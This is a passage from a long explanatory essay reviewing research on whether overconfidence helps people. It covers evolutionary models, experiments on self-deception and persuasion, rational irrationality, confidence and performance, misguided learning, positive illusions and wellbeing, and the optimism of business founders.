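1 / (1 + z)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. It drops to 25% when missing an opportunity is three times as bad as the other mistake, and to 1% when it is 99 times as bad. So even a modest difference between them can justify behaviour that looks very optimistic.

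McKay and Efferson imagine George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. If he thinks a 1% chance of success is enough to justify an approach, and he knows that 2% of women would be interested, he will approach every woman he meets and be turned down 98% of the time. He looks overconfident but knows his odds, like a founder who knowingly takes a long shot.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, make a similar distinction between biases in thinking and biases in outcomes. They argue that explanations based on winning conflicts and explanations based on deceiving oneself to deceive others are both still incomplete. They suggest a better theory might have to consider the mechanisms that produce behaviour and how these limit what can evolve.

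The best reply is that accurate beliefs may be too hard to form and use. To calculate the best choice, a contestant would need to know the value of the prize, the harm a fight would do her, how likely her rival was to claim the prize and how likely she was to win, given the errors that both of them make. Johnson and Fowler show that overconfident contestants behave as if they had done this calculation. Johnson and colleagues add that a biased belief might take less energy, allow faster reactions or be easier to evolve from what the brain already has. Evolution can also get stuck with a fairly good design if every small step towards a better one makes things worse at first.

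McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could be useful if something prevents accurate ones, but they ask what that something is. Simplicity is a good reason to favor overconfidence over elaborate calculation, but a weaker reason to favor it over the rule of claiming a prize unless the rival looks much stronger. That rule is no harder to follow than adding 1 to one's own capability. For the reply to work, it must have been easier for evolution to inflate people's opinions of themselves than to make them willing to act on worse odds. This could be true, but Johnson and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. An inflated belief would also distort other decisions, as with the founder who orders too much stock, whereas a rule about claiming prizes would not.

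The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the psychologist Ryan McKay, who also co-wrote the objection above, reviewed the case for useful false beliefs in general in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). Johnson and Fowler report that the pair found positive illusions to be the only compelling candidate for a false belief that evolution has favoured. According to Johnson and colleagues, McKay and Dennett thought that true beliefs were usually better, but that positive illusions might be an exception because they increase ambition and perseverance.

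Watching what people do isn't enough to tell whether their beliefs are biased. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment in which people searched for fruit in a computer game and predicted whether each search would succeed. They predicted streaks, although the results were as random as coin tosses. Because every way of guessing earned the same amount on average, someone who knew the results were random might have made the same predictions as someone who believed in streaks. A good test has to make biased and accurate beliefs lead to different choices, for example by paying people for accurate estimates of their own performance.

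### Fooling yourself to fool others

People can often see how confident their rivals are, which makes bluffing possible, but contestants in Johnson and Fowler's model cannot. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) modelled players who could overrate their own ability, exaggerate it to others, or do both. Bluffing evolved to a higher level than overconfidence. Both fell when players caught bluffing could lose their overconfidence as well as their bluffing, and overconfidence almost disappeared under the harshest conditions.

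In this model, the most capable players became the most overconfident and also bluffed the most, because they usually won when a rival challenged them. That would fit with highly successful people having inflated opinions of themselves. But their ability came first and made overconfidence safe for them, and a weak player who copied them would lose more fights.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people believe their own bluffs because lying is hard to do well. Liars may give themselves away by fidgeting or sounding hesitant, while someone who believes the false claim has nothing to conceal. Johnson and Fowler quote his description of self-deception as "hiding the truth from yourself to hide it more deeply from others". If he is right, people should become more overconfident when they have someone to persuade, and the extra confidence should make them more persuasive.

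In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested both predictions. In their main experiment, 288 people in Munich took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and was paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates. Since half of each group is in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged 50%.

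The people who expected an interview gave an average of 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. This difference was barely statistically significant, and leaving out one very pessimistic person made it non-significant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. In both experiments, people with nobody to persuade also overrated themselves, so the prospect of an interview explains only part of the overconfidence.

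To find out whether confidence was persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave contestants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time. This made some people more confident than others who had performed equally well. Each contestant then sat opposite an interviewer and stated in one sentence their chance of being in the top two. Interviewers earned more if they judged correctly. For each percentage point of extra private confidence, interviewers raised their estimate of the contestant's chance by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this effect came from the number the contestant stated and half from other cues, as Trivers would have expected.

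By that estimate, the prospect of an interview raised confidence enough to improve a contestant's rating by one or two points. This advantage was small, but the prize for an accurate estimate was only €3, so an extra error of a few points cost just a few cents on average. One contestant's gain was also entirely the others' loss, because interviewers' ratings of the four contestants had to add up to the same total. If all four had become equally overconfident, none of them would have gained.

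Some interviewers first had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Their ratings followed contestants' real performance, and confidence no longer seemed to help. This is weak evidence, because very few contestants in those sessions had, by chance, received misleading feedback. If the result held up, it would suggest that overconfidence works best on people who are bad at judging it.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same basic pattern in a separate experiment. Participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others, and this extra confidence made them more persuasive. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways that were likely to bring good news, which suggests how people might end up with a useful false belief without deciding to. Soldà and colleagues also describe work by Gary Charness and co-authors,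 in which people stated higher confidence when doing so could scare a competitor out of a tournament. A public statement like that could be a bluff, so it is weaker evidence of self-deception than a private estimate that people are paid to get right.

### Debaters who convince themselves

Laboratory tasks are unfamiliar and have low stakes. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) looked for the same effect among 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions. Organisers assign each debater at random to argue for or against a motion, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or chance. After debaters prepared for 15 minutes, but before they spoke, the researchers paid them for accurate answers to questions about 19 motions.

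Debaters were more inclined to believe facts that would help their own side, with an average gap of about 7 percentage points between the two sides. The sides also differed by about 6 points in how likely they thought it was that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. The question excluded their own debate so that confidence in their own speaking would not affect the answer. Both gaps remained after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. Before the debate, the two sides showed no clear difference in their donations to charities connected with the motion.

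These effects were about 21% as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs less but were just as prone to overrate their side's chances.

Debaters whose beliefs happened to suit the side they had drawn received higher scores from the judges. This is some evidence that believing what you say makes you more convincing, but it doesn't show that debaters' beliefs shifted toward their side because the shift was useful. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side, which explained part of the shift. Someone who spends fifteen minutes thinking of reasons for a view may find it more plausible even if that doesn't improve their performance. A founder who gives the same optimistic pitch every day could convince herself in this way, whether or not it helps her raise money.

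### Status, and what happens after exposure

In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that people who overrated their abilities gained more status in groups, because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. The researchers also found that making people want status more led them to rate themselves higher on skills that would help them get it.

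These groups mostly could not find out how good anyone really was. In a follow-up, *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013), Jessica Kennedy, Anderson and Don Moore let group members learn the truth. The groups still thought well of the overconfident members and did not punish them. In *Is overconfidence a social liability?* (2019), however, Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that once observers knew how people had performed, they thought worse of those who had made overconfident claims in words than of those who had been cautious. People who had only looked and sounded confident kept their advantage, perhaps because they had made no claim that could turn out to be false.

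Acting confident may therefore be safer than making confident forecasts. A person could also seem very sure of herself while privately holding accurate views, although Trivers would say this is hard to keep up.

### When being wrong costs the believer nothing

Some beliefs bring social rewards without affecting any decision that matters to the believer. The economist Bryan Caplan coined the phrase "rational irrationality" for this in the early 2000s, as he recalls on Econlib. In his theory, people weigh the pleasure of a false belief against the harm they expect it to do to themselves, and they believe what they like when that harm is close to zero.

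Suppose a policy would cost every citizen $1,000, and a voter enjoys believing in it because her friends do. If the chance that her vote decides the election is one in a million, supporting the policy costs her a tenth of a cent on average. Even a little approval from her friends is worth more than that. But if most voters do the same, the policy passes and each of them loses $1,000.

Caplan gives the example, quoted in *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, of an army whose soldiers believe that death in a holy war brings great rewards. The belief is harmless to them in peacetime. When they start losing a battle, acting on it becomes extremely dangerous, and they run away. Once they are safe, they can go back to believing it. Caplan infers that on some level the believers remain aware of the harm their beliefs can do them.

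The *Tragedy* post applies similar reasoning to the social benefits of false beliefs. Those benefits go to the believer, whereas the benefits of accurate thinking in science and engineering are spread across everyone in a rich country, including people who contributed nothing. An individual can therefore hold a comforting false belief and still benefit from modern medicine.

The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view in an interview that Caplan quotes on Econlib. He thinks most people are rational about things like keeping a job and getting their children to school, because mistakes there have consequences. When a belief concerns the distant past or remote centres of power, he thinks they care more about whether it is uplifting or makes a good story than whether it is true. One reader asked how this could explain people who went on calling Covid-19 a hoax while they or their relatives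 were dying of it. Another replied that most doubters never had such an experience. That explains why the belief was common, but not why some people kept it even as the disease was killing them or their relatives.

The debating study includes a small test of whether people give up convenient beliefs when being wrong loses them more money. At two of the competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for accurate answers between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the bias in debaters' factual beliefs. Their bias about which side would win was smaller with the larger prize, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. People may respond when their lives are at stake, like Caplan's soldiers, and still not notice smaller incentives.

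If Caplan is right, a successful person's strangest beliefs should be about subjects where being wrong doesn't hurt them. A founder could hold absurd views about ancient history and still judge her customers accurately. Power can make such beliefs harmful to other people. An ordinary voter's false belief about trade has almost no effect on policy, but a head of government with the same belief could make millions of people poorer while losing very little themselves.

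## Does overrating yourself improve performance or happiness?

People might gain from overrating themselves even when they have no rival to beat and nobody to persuade. Confidence could steady their nerves, make them work harder or make them happier. Economists have modeled all three effects. In experiments, though, raising people's confidence has done less for their performance than one might expect from the models.

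### Confidence that makes itself partly true

Emotions affect performance, as when nerves spoil a wedding toast. In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) add this effect to a standard model of decision-making and show that biases in how people process information, such as remembering successes better than failures, can then make them better off.

Suppose a violinist is deciding whether to enter a competition with a prize worth 100. Her chance of winning is 0.3 + 0.4b, where b is the chance she believes she has. The only accurate belief is 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. If she believes 0.8, she plays better and her true chance rises to 0.62, which is still lower than she thinks. Whether this helps her depends on what it costs to enter:

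| Cost of entering | Believes 0.5: average result | Believes 0.8: average result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Enters, gains 10 | Enters, gains 22 |
| 55 | Stays out, 0 | Enters, gains 7 |
| 65 | Stays out, 0 | Enters, loses 3 |
| 85 | Stays out, 0 | Stays out, 0 |

At a cost of 65, she enters because she expects to gain 15, but the false belief doesn't improve her playing enough to cover the cost. If she faces many competitions, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 100, she earns 17.6 on average with the false belief and 12.5 with the accurate one.

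As with the founder whose confidence raised her project's chance of success, a large overestimate helps the violinist only if confidence has a large effect. If her chance were 0.45 + 0.1b, the accurate belief would still be 0.5 and still earn 12.5, but believing 0.8 would earn only 10.4. Believing 0.6 would earn 12.6, very slightly more than the accurate belief. A small overestimate does almost no harm because the only extra competitions she enters are ones that were almost worth entering. So in this model, a little overconfidence can be worthwhile whenever confidence helps at all.

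The violinist would do even better if she had steady hands without the false belief. If breathing exercises raised her chance to 0.62 and she knew it, she would enter if it cost 55 but not if it cost 65.

### A remedy for weak will

Confidence might also get people to do things they would otherwise put off. Bénabou and Tirole (2002) argue in *Self-confidence and personal motivation* that this makes it valuable for people with imperfect willpower.

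Suppose a student values passing an exam at 100 and can pass only if she revises. Revising gives her a 60% chance of passing but takes effort that she weighs at 40. When she plans her term, revising looks worthwhile because the expected benefit of 60 exceeds the effort. On the evening itself, she counts the future benefit at only half its value, or 30, so she watches television instead. If she wrongly believed that her chance was 90%, she would count the benefit as 45 and revise, which would leave her 20 better off by her own earlier reckoning.

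The false belief helps her by offsetting her weak willpower, much as ignorance protected the smoker who discounted future harm. A student with good willpower would have revised anyway. The belief can also make her revise when it isn't worth the effort. If the true chance were 30%, revising would bring an expected benefit of only 30 for an effort of 40, but a student who believed the chance was 90% would still revise. A study group or an early deadline might get her to revise without misleading her about which exams are worth taking.

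Bénabou and Tirole also consider how a person could come to hold such a belief. She might avoid finding out how good she is, or forget her failures. But if she knows that she tends to forget failures, she has less reason to think well of herself when she can't remember any. They conclude that positive thinking can make people better off but can also be self-defeating, and that people may continue it even when it is.

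The argument assumes that effort pays off more for people with more talent, so that a person who thinks she is able also thinks that trying is worthwhile. Sometimes talent makes effort less necessary instead. A student who thinks she has a 90% chance of passing without revising, and 95% if she revises, will see little point in revising.

### Looking forward to good things

A person who expects success can enjoy the prospect of it for years. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker treat this enjoyment as part of what people want from life. According to Qiao's summary of their theory in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), the best beliefs balance the pleasure of optimism against the losses from the worse decisions it causes.

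Their theory implies that the best belief is usually somewhat too optimistic. A small departure from the best option, or from the best amount to invest, does little harm, while a small increase in optimism brings pleasure straight away. Suppose a shopkeeper overrates her chance of success by x percentage points. This gives her x units of pleasure but leads her to invest too much, which loses her x²/20 units. An error of 2 points brings 2 units of pleasure and a loss of 0.2. An error of 10 points brings 10 units and a loss of 5, which is her largest net gain. At 20 points, the loss equals the pleasure. If bad decisions did more harm, the best error would be smaller.

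People seem to lean slightly towards beliefs they would like to be true. In Qiao's laboratory experiment, a computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and participants saw a ball drawn from it. They knew two possible accounts of which colours each urn held, and the same ball could be evidence for X on one account and for Y on the other. In some rounds, participants earned more if the computer had picked X, which raised their reported belief in X by 1.7 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.4 points among the roughly 17% of participants who seemed to rely on whichever account fitted the ball best, and 0.5 points among the majority, who weighed up both accounts.

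These results are consistent with wishful thinking in general and don't show that the pleasure was worth the errors. Qiao's model leaves out the pleasure of anticipation. Other experiments that paid people more for one outcome have had different results. According to Qiao, one by Kai Barron (2021) found that people responded to evidence roughly as they should, with no clear preference for good news.

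### What happens when experimenters raise confidence

Confident people often perform well, but that could be because good performers know they are good. To find out whether confidence itself helps, an experimenter has to raise it in randomly chosen people and compare their performance with that of the others.

In a well-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Keep Your Fingers Crossed!* (2010), Lysann Damisch and colleagues asked 28 students to putt a golf ball ten times, and told half of them that their ball had been lucky so far. Those students holed 6.4 putts on average, against 4.8 for the rest. In experiments with other tasks, Damisch and colleagues traced the benefit of lucky charms to greater confidence. Robert Calin-Jageman and Tracy Caldwell (2014) repeated the golf experiment twice, with more than a hundred people each time, and found that people with the "lucky" ball did almost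 exactly as well as everyone else. Their larger samples make their result much more believable.

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (2015), Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore compared the effects of optimism with people's predictions. People made more optimistic about a task kept at it longer, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory would suggest, but their performance improved less than other participants had predicted. Persistence helps only when spending more time on a task leads to better results.

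In some studies, confidence hurt performance. Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues (2002) had 87 students play a game in which they had to work out a hidden pattern from clues. The researchers raised the confidence of 43 of the students, who then did worse in the next game. In a second study with 104 students, confident players were more likely to make logical errors, apparently because they were too sure they had understood the clues. Donelson Forsyth and colleagues (2007) sent weekly emails to students who were struggling in a psychology course. Some emails combined review questions with messages meant to boost the students' self-esteem. The weakest students who received those messages got worse marks afterwards.

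Confidence can also change which tasks people take on. Barron and Gravert (2018), in *Beliefs and actions*, raised participants' confidence before they chose how to be paid for their work. This made them more likely to choose a scheme in which pay depended heavily on ability, a bad choice for those with low ability.

None of these experiments reproduces the deep conviction that founders describe, which may last for years and get them through many setbacks. A remark about a golf ball is a much weaker influence. Still, the evidence gives little reason to think confidence has an effect as large as the 0.4 in the violinist's formula. If the effect is closer to 0.1, only a slight overestimate is beneficial overall.

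### Blaming everything else

A person who overrates herself will often get worse results than she expects. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) models what happens if she never questions her own ability. She blames her circumstances and changes her behaviour to suit, which makes her results even worse and leads her to blame her circumstances more.

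One of their examples is a team leader deciding how much work to delegate. Suppose that output depends on her ability and the team's quality, and that she should delegate more to a better team:

output = ability + team quality − 0.5 × (gap between delegation and team quality)

Her ability is 50, but she is certain that it is 60. The team's quality is 50, and at first she believes this and delegates accordingly. She expects an output of 110 and gets 100. She concludes that the team must be worse than she thought. A quality of 43.3 would explain the result, so she cuts delegation to 43.3. But this is too little for the real team, so output falls again. The table shows what happens if she keeps each level of delegation long enough to see its average result:

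| Stage | Believed team quality | Output she expects | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 43.3 | 103.3 | 96.7 |
| 3 | 38.9 | 98.9 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 35.9 | 95.9 | 93.0 |
| Eventually | 30 | 90 | 90 |

She stops at 30 because her results then match her expectations exactly, so she has no evidence to make her doubt her badly wrong opinion of the team. If company rules had fixed delegation at 50, she would still have underrated the team, but only as far as 43.3, and output would have stayed at 100. Here, the freedom to act on what she learns makes both her beliefs and her results worse.

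Strangely, the error grows when good decisions matter more. If each point of mistaken delegation reduced output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, she would end up believing that the team's quality was 0, and output would fall to 60. Overrating herself by 10 points would then lower output by 40.

Underrating herself would do much less harm. A leader who thought her ability was 40 would be pleasantly surprised at first and would raise her opinion of the team to 70. She would then delegate too much, see output fall and lower her opinion, which would settle at 56.7, with output at 96.7. Heidhues and colleagues show that, in this kind of model, an underconfident person's eventual loss can't exceed the size of her error about herself, while an overconfident person's loss can be many times larger.

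They find similar spirals in management writing, in which a manager tightens control over a disappointing employee, who then loses motivation and does worse. They also suggest that overconfident people may give up on projects too easily, rather than persisting too long as is popularly thought. Overconfidence makes people keen to start a project, but they may drop it for another as they become gloomier about their circumstances.

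The same reasoning can reverse Bénabou and Tirole's conclusion about effort. A student who overrates her talent gets a lower mark than she expected, decides that studying helps less than she thought, and studies less. Heidhues and colleagues expect this when talent does little or nothing to increase the benefit of effort. If the benefit rises steeply with talent, confidence can still make people work harder.

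In some cases, blaming circumstances does no harm. Suppose the leader only has to choose how hard to work, and the right choice depends on the sum of her ability and the team's. If she overrates herself by 10, she will come to underrate the team by 10, get the sum right and work exactly as hard as she should.

Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, proves a more general result of this kind. In a broad class of repeated decisions, people who learn with a wrong model of their situation never do better in the long run than those who learn with a correct one. This doesn't contradict the violinist example, because Ghosh assumes that beliefs affect results only through people's choices, while the violinist's belief also affects how well she plays.

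### Do people really learn this way?

Three experiments have tested the theory of Heidhues and colleagues. In all three, overconfident people became too pessimistic about their circumstances. But two found the effect small or smaller than the theory predicts, and the third found no sign that people's own choices made things worse.

For *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (2022), Götte and Kozakiewicz gave 171 men in Bonn an intelligence test and asked them how they thought they had ranked. The men then guessed hidden numbers between −10 and 10, with four attempts at each. After each guess, they saw a score that depended on the number, how close the guess was to it and their true rank in the test. A man who overrated his rank would see a lower score than he expected and could explain it by assuming the number was low.

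After one round of feedback, the 79 overconfident men guessed 3.7 points too low on average. Two attempts later, they guessed 4.5 points too low. When later feedback did not depend on their latest guess, their guesses did not keep falling, so the interaction between guesses and feedback seems to have caused the decline. Underconfident men guessed 2.8 points higher than at their first attempt, relative to the number, and then more than halved that error.

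For overconfident men, the drift was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, partly because they held their opinions of themselves less firmly than it assumes. They overrated their rank by 29 percentile points before the task and by 16.5 afterwards. Götte and Kozakiewicz ran the task again with 155 other men, whose scores depended on a stranger's test result. Overconfident men ended up about 1.1 points further from the number when their own intelligence was in question, which suggests that pride made them slower to learn.

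Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, let people make 1,000 investment decisions in a project whose profits depended on the project's quality and on their own rank in an intelligence test. About a third of the participants were completely certain that they had done better on the test than they had. As predicted, these people became too pessimistic about the project, and their investments fell further and further below the best level. But people whose own investments shaped the feedback did no worse than people whose feedback came from a fixed level of investment. This goes against the central idea that people's own choices drive the downward spiral. Plentiful feedback also made participants less overconfident, perhaps more so when it came from their own choices.

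The smallest effect came from an online study, *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (Marray, Krishna and Tang, 2020). It gave 189 people five short quizzes and told them that a computer would mark some of their correct answers as wrong. The computer credited half of their correct answers. People who had overrated their scores came to think the marking was harsher than it was, but their estimate of the share credited fell by only 0.05 over the experiment, and the change between the first and last quizzes was not statistically significant. Their time per quiz also fell faster than other people's, by about 14 seconds a round, but this difference was only weakly significant.

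The spiral therefore looks real but slower and weaker than in the theory, at least in tasks that last an hour or two and give clear feedback. A team leader gets vaguer feedback and has more pride at stake, which could make the spiral worse. But she also has years to learn how able she is, and colleagues who may tell her.

### Overconfidence by accident

Heidhues and colleagues assume that people are certain of their inflated estimates of their own ability. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) show in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* that lasting overconfidence can arise without this assumption. The people in their model start with open minds, consider the right possibilities and reason perfectly from what they see.

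Their example is a firm that advertises. Its sales equal a baseline that reflects how good the firm is, plus a return on each unit of advertising, plus luck. The firm knows neither the baseline nor the return, and in each period it buys the amount of advertising that looks best for that period. If both true values are 10 and x units of advertising cost x²/2, the best choice is to buy 10 units.

A firm could instead come to believe that the return is 8 and the baseline is 26. It buys 8 units and expects sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. Its actual average sales are 10 + 10 × 8 = 90. The firm overrates itself and underrates its advertising, but it can't learn this from its sales figures as long as it keeps buying 8 units. After advertising costs, it earns 58 a period when it could have earned 60.

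The firm could discover its mistake by varying its spending widely enough, because only one pair of values fits the sales at two different spending levels. But as it grows more certain, it varies its spending less, which gives it less to learn from. Kaji and colleagues prove that a firm that always chooses what looks best for the current period will almost never learn the true values. They also simulated 2,000 firms that began with the same beliefs, which were correct on average, and differed only in luck. After 5,000 periods, 56% of them overrated their baseline and 44% underrated it. An earlier model, in Lemoine's *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (2018), also showed that rational learning about one's own ability can produce lasting overconfidence and underconfidence.

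*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) offers an explanation, not based on vanity, for why overconfidence seems to be more common than underconfidence even if chance produces both. In its model, people compare their current view of the world with a rival one and switch if the rival explains their experience much better. An overconfident person's view of her circumstances tends to reinforce itself, as the team leader's did, and can end up fitting her results perfectly. An underconfident person's view keeps correcting itself, so it is less likely to last.

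These are theories, and nobody has shown how much real overconfidence they explain. But they weaken one inference behind the bell-curve claim, because a successful founder who overrates herself may have been trying to be accurate all along and never tried the experiment that would have corrected her.

### Do positive illusions make people happier?

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mentally healthy people do not see themselves accurately. They claimed that most people have positive illusions, which help them to be happy, care about others and do productive and creative work. This challenged the common view among psychologists that seeing oneself accurately is part of mental health.

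Part of the evidence came from people with depression. In an experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson (1979), students chose whether to press a button and judged how much control they had over a green light. Students who were not depressed sometimes thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students were more accurate. However, *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Amelia Dev and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with two new groups and did not find this pattern.

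Critics also objected that many studies asked people to compare themselves with the average person and counted a favourable answer as an illusion, even though some people really are better than average. Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder (1995) instead compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by friends or trained examiners. The people who described themselves too favourably tended to have poor social skills and to be less well adjusted, both five years earlier and five years later. Measures of happiness have a related problem, because someone who gives flattering answers about her intelligence may do the same about her happiness.

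A more technical objection concerns the difference score, which many researchers have used to measure illusion. They subtract a person's real ability from her opinion of it, so a positive score means that she overrates herself. Imagine four people whose wellbeing depends entirely on how highly they think of themselves and not at all on whether they are right:

| Person | Real ability | Self-rating | Difference score | Wellbeing |
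|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 | +4 | 8 |
| Cara | 8 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Wellbeing rises with the difference score, from 4 for Cara to an average of 6 for Ann and Dan and 8 for Ben. This doesn't show that illusions make people happy, because Ann has no illusions and is as happy as Ben. The score doesn't separate having a high opinion of oneself from having too high an opinion, since a higher self-rating raises both.

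To separate them, researchers can estimate the two effects side by side:

wellbeing = constant + p × self-rating + q × real ability

If rating yourself highly is all that matters for happiness, p will be positive and q will be zero, as it is for these four people. If the overrating itself helps, p will be positive and q negative, because among people with the same self-rating, the less able ones will be happier.

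In *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?*, Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) analyzed five studies with 2,823 participants in all. They compared people's scores on reasoning and vocabulary tests with their opinions of their own abilities, and used six measures of personal and social adjustment. For most of these measures, the data best fit the explanation that people who rated their abilities highly tended to be better adjusted, whether or not they were right. In a few cases, overrating oneself had an effect of its own. The results generally went against the idea that accuracy is best, and against the popular view that it is best to overrate oneself slightly.

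Michael Dufner and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 299 samples, with nearly 127,000 people, in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*. People who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, and this held for both sexes and across ages and cultures. Overrating oneself also predicted later improvements in wellbeing, which makes it less likely that happiness simply caused the high opinions. People who overrated themselves made a better impression on strangers, but not on people who knew them well. Those who exaggerated their competence seemed more capable to others but less warm.

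A meta-analysis shares the weaknesses of the studies it combines, so some of this link with wellbeing probably reflects high self-views rather than inflated ones. That distinction is little help to someone who can't improve her ability. Dan can reach Ben's level of wellbeing only by overrating himself, if he can believe it. Someone who can improve could instead become like Ann, whose opinion of herself is as high as Ben's but accurate.

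## Do overconfident founders, executives and investors do better?

People in business risk their savings and careers, so the stakes are higher than in most experiments. But researchers can't randomly assign overconfidence to founders and chief executives, so most of their results are correlations. They look for signs of overconfidence in survey answers, forecasting errors and the dates on which executives cash in their share options.

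"Doing better" can also mean several things. Overconfidence might make people more likely to start a company without making the company more likely to succeed, and it might lower the average founder's income even if a few founders become very rich.

### Founders

New business owners tend to be very optimistic about their chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm. On average, the owners put their odds of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third said 10 out of 10. When asked about "any business like yours", they gave average odds of 5.9 out of 10. About 68% thought their own odds were better than those of similar firms, and 5% thought they were worse.

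Earlier studies had found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, so the owners were probably too optimistic as a group, though some businesses that changed hands may have been sold at a profit. Their optimism also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, explained only 1% of the variation in the odds they gave.

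Cooper and colleagues did not report whether the most confident owners went on to do better. The typical owner had already been in business for a year, so the survey missed firms that failed quickly. Some of the owners' confidence may also have come after they decided to start a business, since people tend to talk up choices they have made. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship*, found that employees who would later work for themselves already overestimated their future finances more than other employees did, and that they became even more optimistic once they were self-employed.

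In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide at the same time whether to enter a made-up market with a limited number of profitable places. The best-ranked entrants filled those places and shared $50, while every other entrant lost $10. With four places, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would together lose the same $50 that the winners gained. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on how well players did at puzzles or a quiz.

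More players entered when the ranking depended on skill, which lowered the average profit. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to forget that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. Since the same people played both kinds of round, the experiment is good evidence that competing on skill caused the extra entry, but weaker evidence that overconfidence was the reason. Grieco and Hogarth ran their own experiment and concluded that people prefer uncertain bets when the uncertainty is about their own competence, even if they don't overrate themselves.

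The effect also depends on the market. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes an experiment by Don Moore and colleagues (2007) in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. This fits the finding that people rank themselves too high on easy tasks and too low on hard ones. If the result holds outside the laboratory, there might be too many cafés and too few chip factories.

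*Curb Your Enthusiasm* (de Meza, Dawson and colleagues, 2019) used a survey that followed British households from 1991 to 2008. It counted employees as optimistic if their finances turned out worse than they had forecast. Among employees who later became self-employed, those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism, after adjusting for their earnings as employees.

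De Meza and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimists leave good jobs for poor businesses. Suppose a job pays £30,000, and the business someone could start would pay anything from nothing to £60,000, with every amount equally likely. A realist knows what her business would pay. An optimist overestimates it by £10,000, so he quits for any business that would really pay more than £20,000.

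| | Realists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Share who start a business | 50% | 67% |
| Average income of those who start one | £45,000 | £40,000 |
| Average income of everyone, including those who stay | £37,500 | £36,700 |
| Share of everyone who earn over £50,000 | 17% | 17% |

In this example, optimism leads people to start more businesses and slightly lowers their average income. It doesn't change a person's chance of a very high income, because anyone with an excellent business idea would have acted on it anyway.

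The measure of optimism may partly reflect bad luck. An employee who sensibly forecasts £30,000 but earns £27,000 in a bad year looks like an optimist. Her pay will probably recover the following year, so this mismeasurement should make "optimists" appear to earn more later. De Meza and colleagues found that pattern among people who remained employees, which makes the opposite result among the self-employed more convincing.

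The study measured optimism before people started their businesses, so a failing business can't have caused it. The optimism could still be a sign of something else, such as a tendency to make rash decisions. People who later divorced also tended to be financial optimists. The study can't show whether the same person would have earned more with a more accurate forecast.

Studies of founders already running firms have produced conflicting results. Hmieleski and Baron (2009), in *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, found that the firms of more optimistic founders grew more slowly in revenue and employment. According to the blog post *Optimism*, the study covered 207 entrepreneurs, and the relationship was strongest among experienced founders in fast-changing industries. But *Social networks as mediator in entrepreneurial optimism and new venture performance*, a study of 142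 Chinese entrepreneurs, found that optimists had larger social networks and more successful firms. *Thanks, but No Thanks* also found benefits for highly optimistic founders, although they raised less outside money.

These studies may disagree partly because of what they measure. People who generally expect good things to happen don't necessarily hold a false belief, especially if good things usually do happen to them. *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies and found that the effects of overconfidence differed between overestimation, overplacement and overprecision, and between phases of starting a business.

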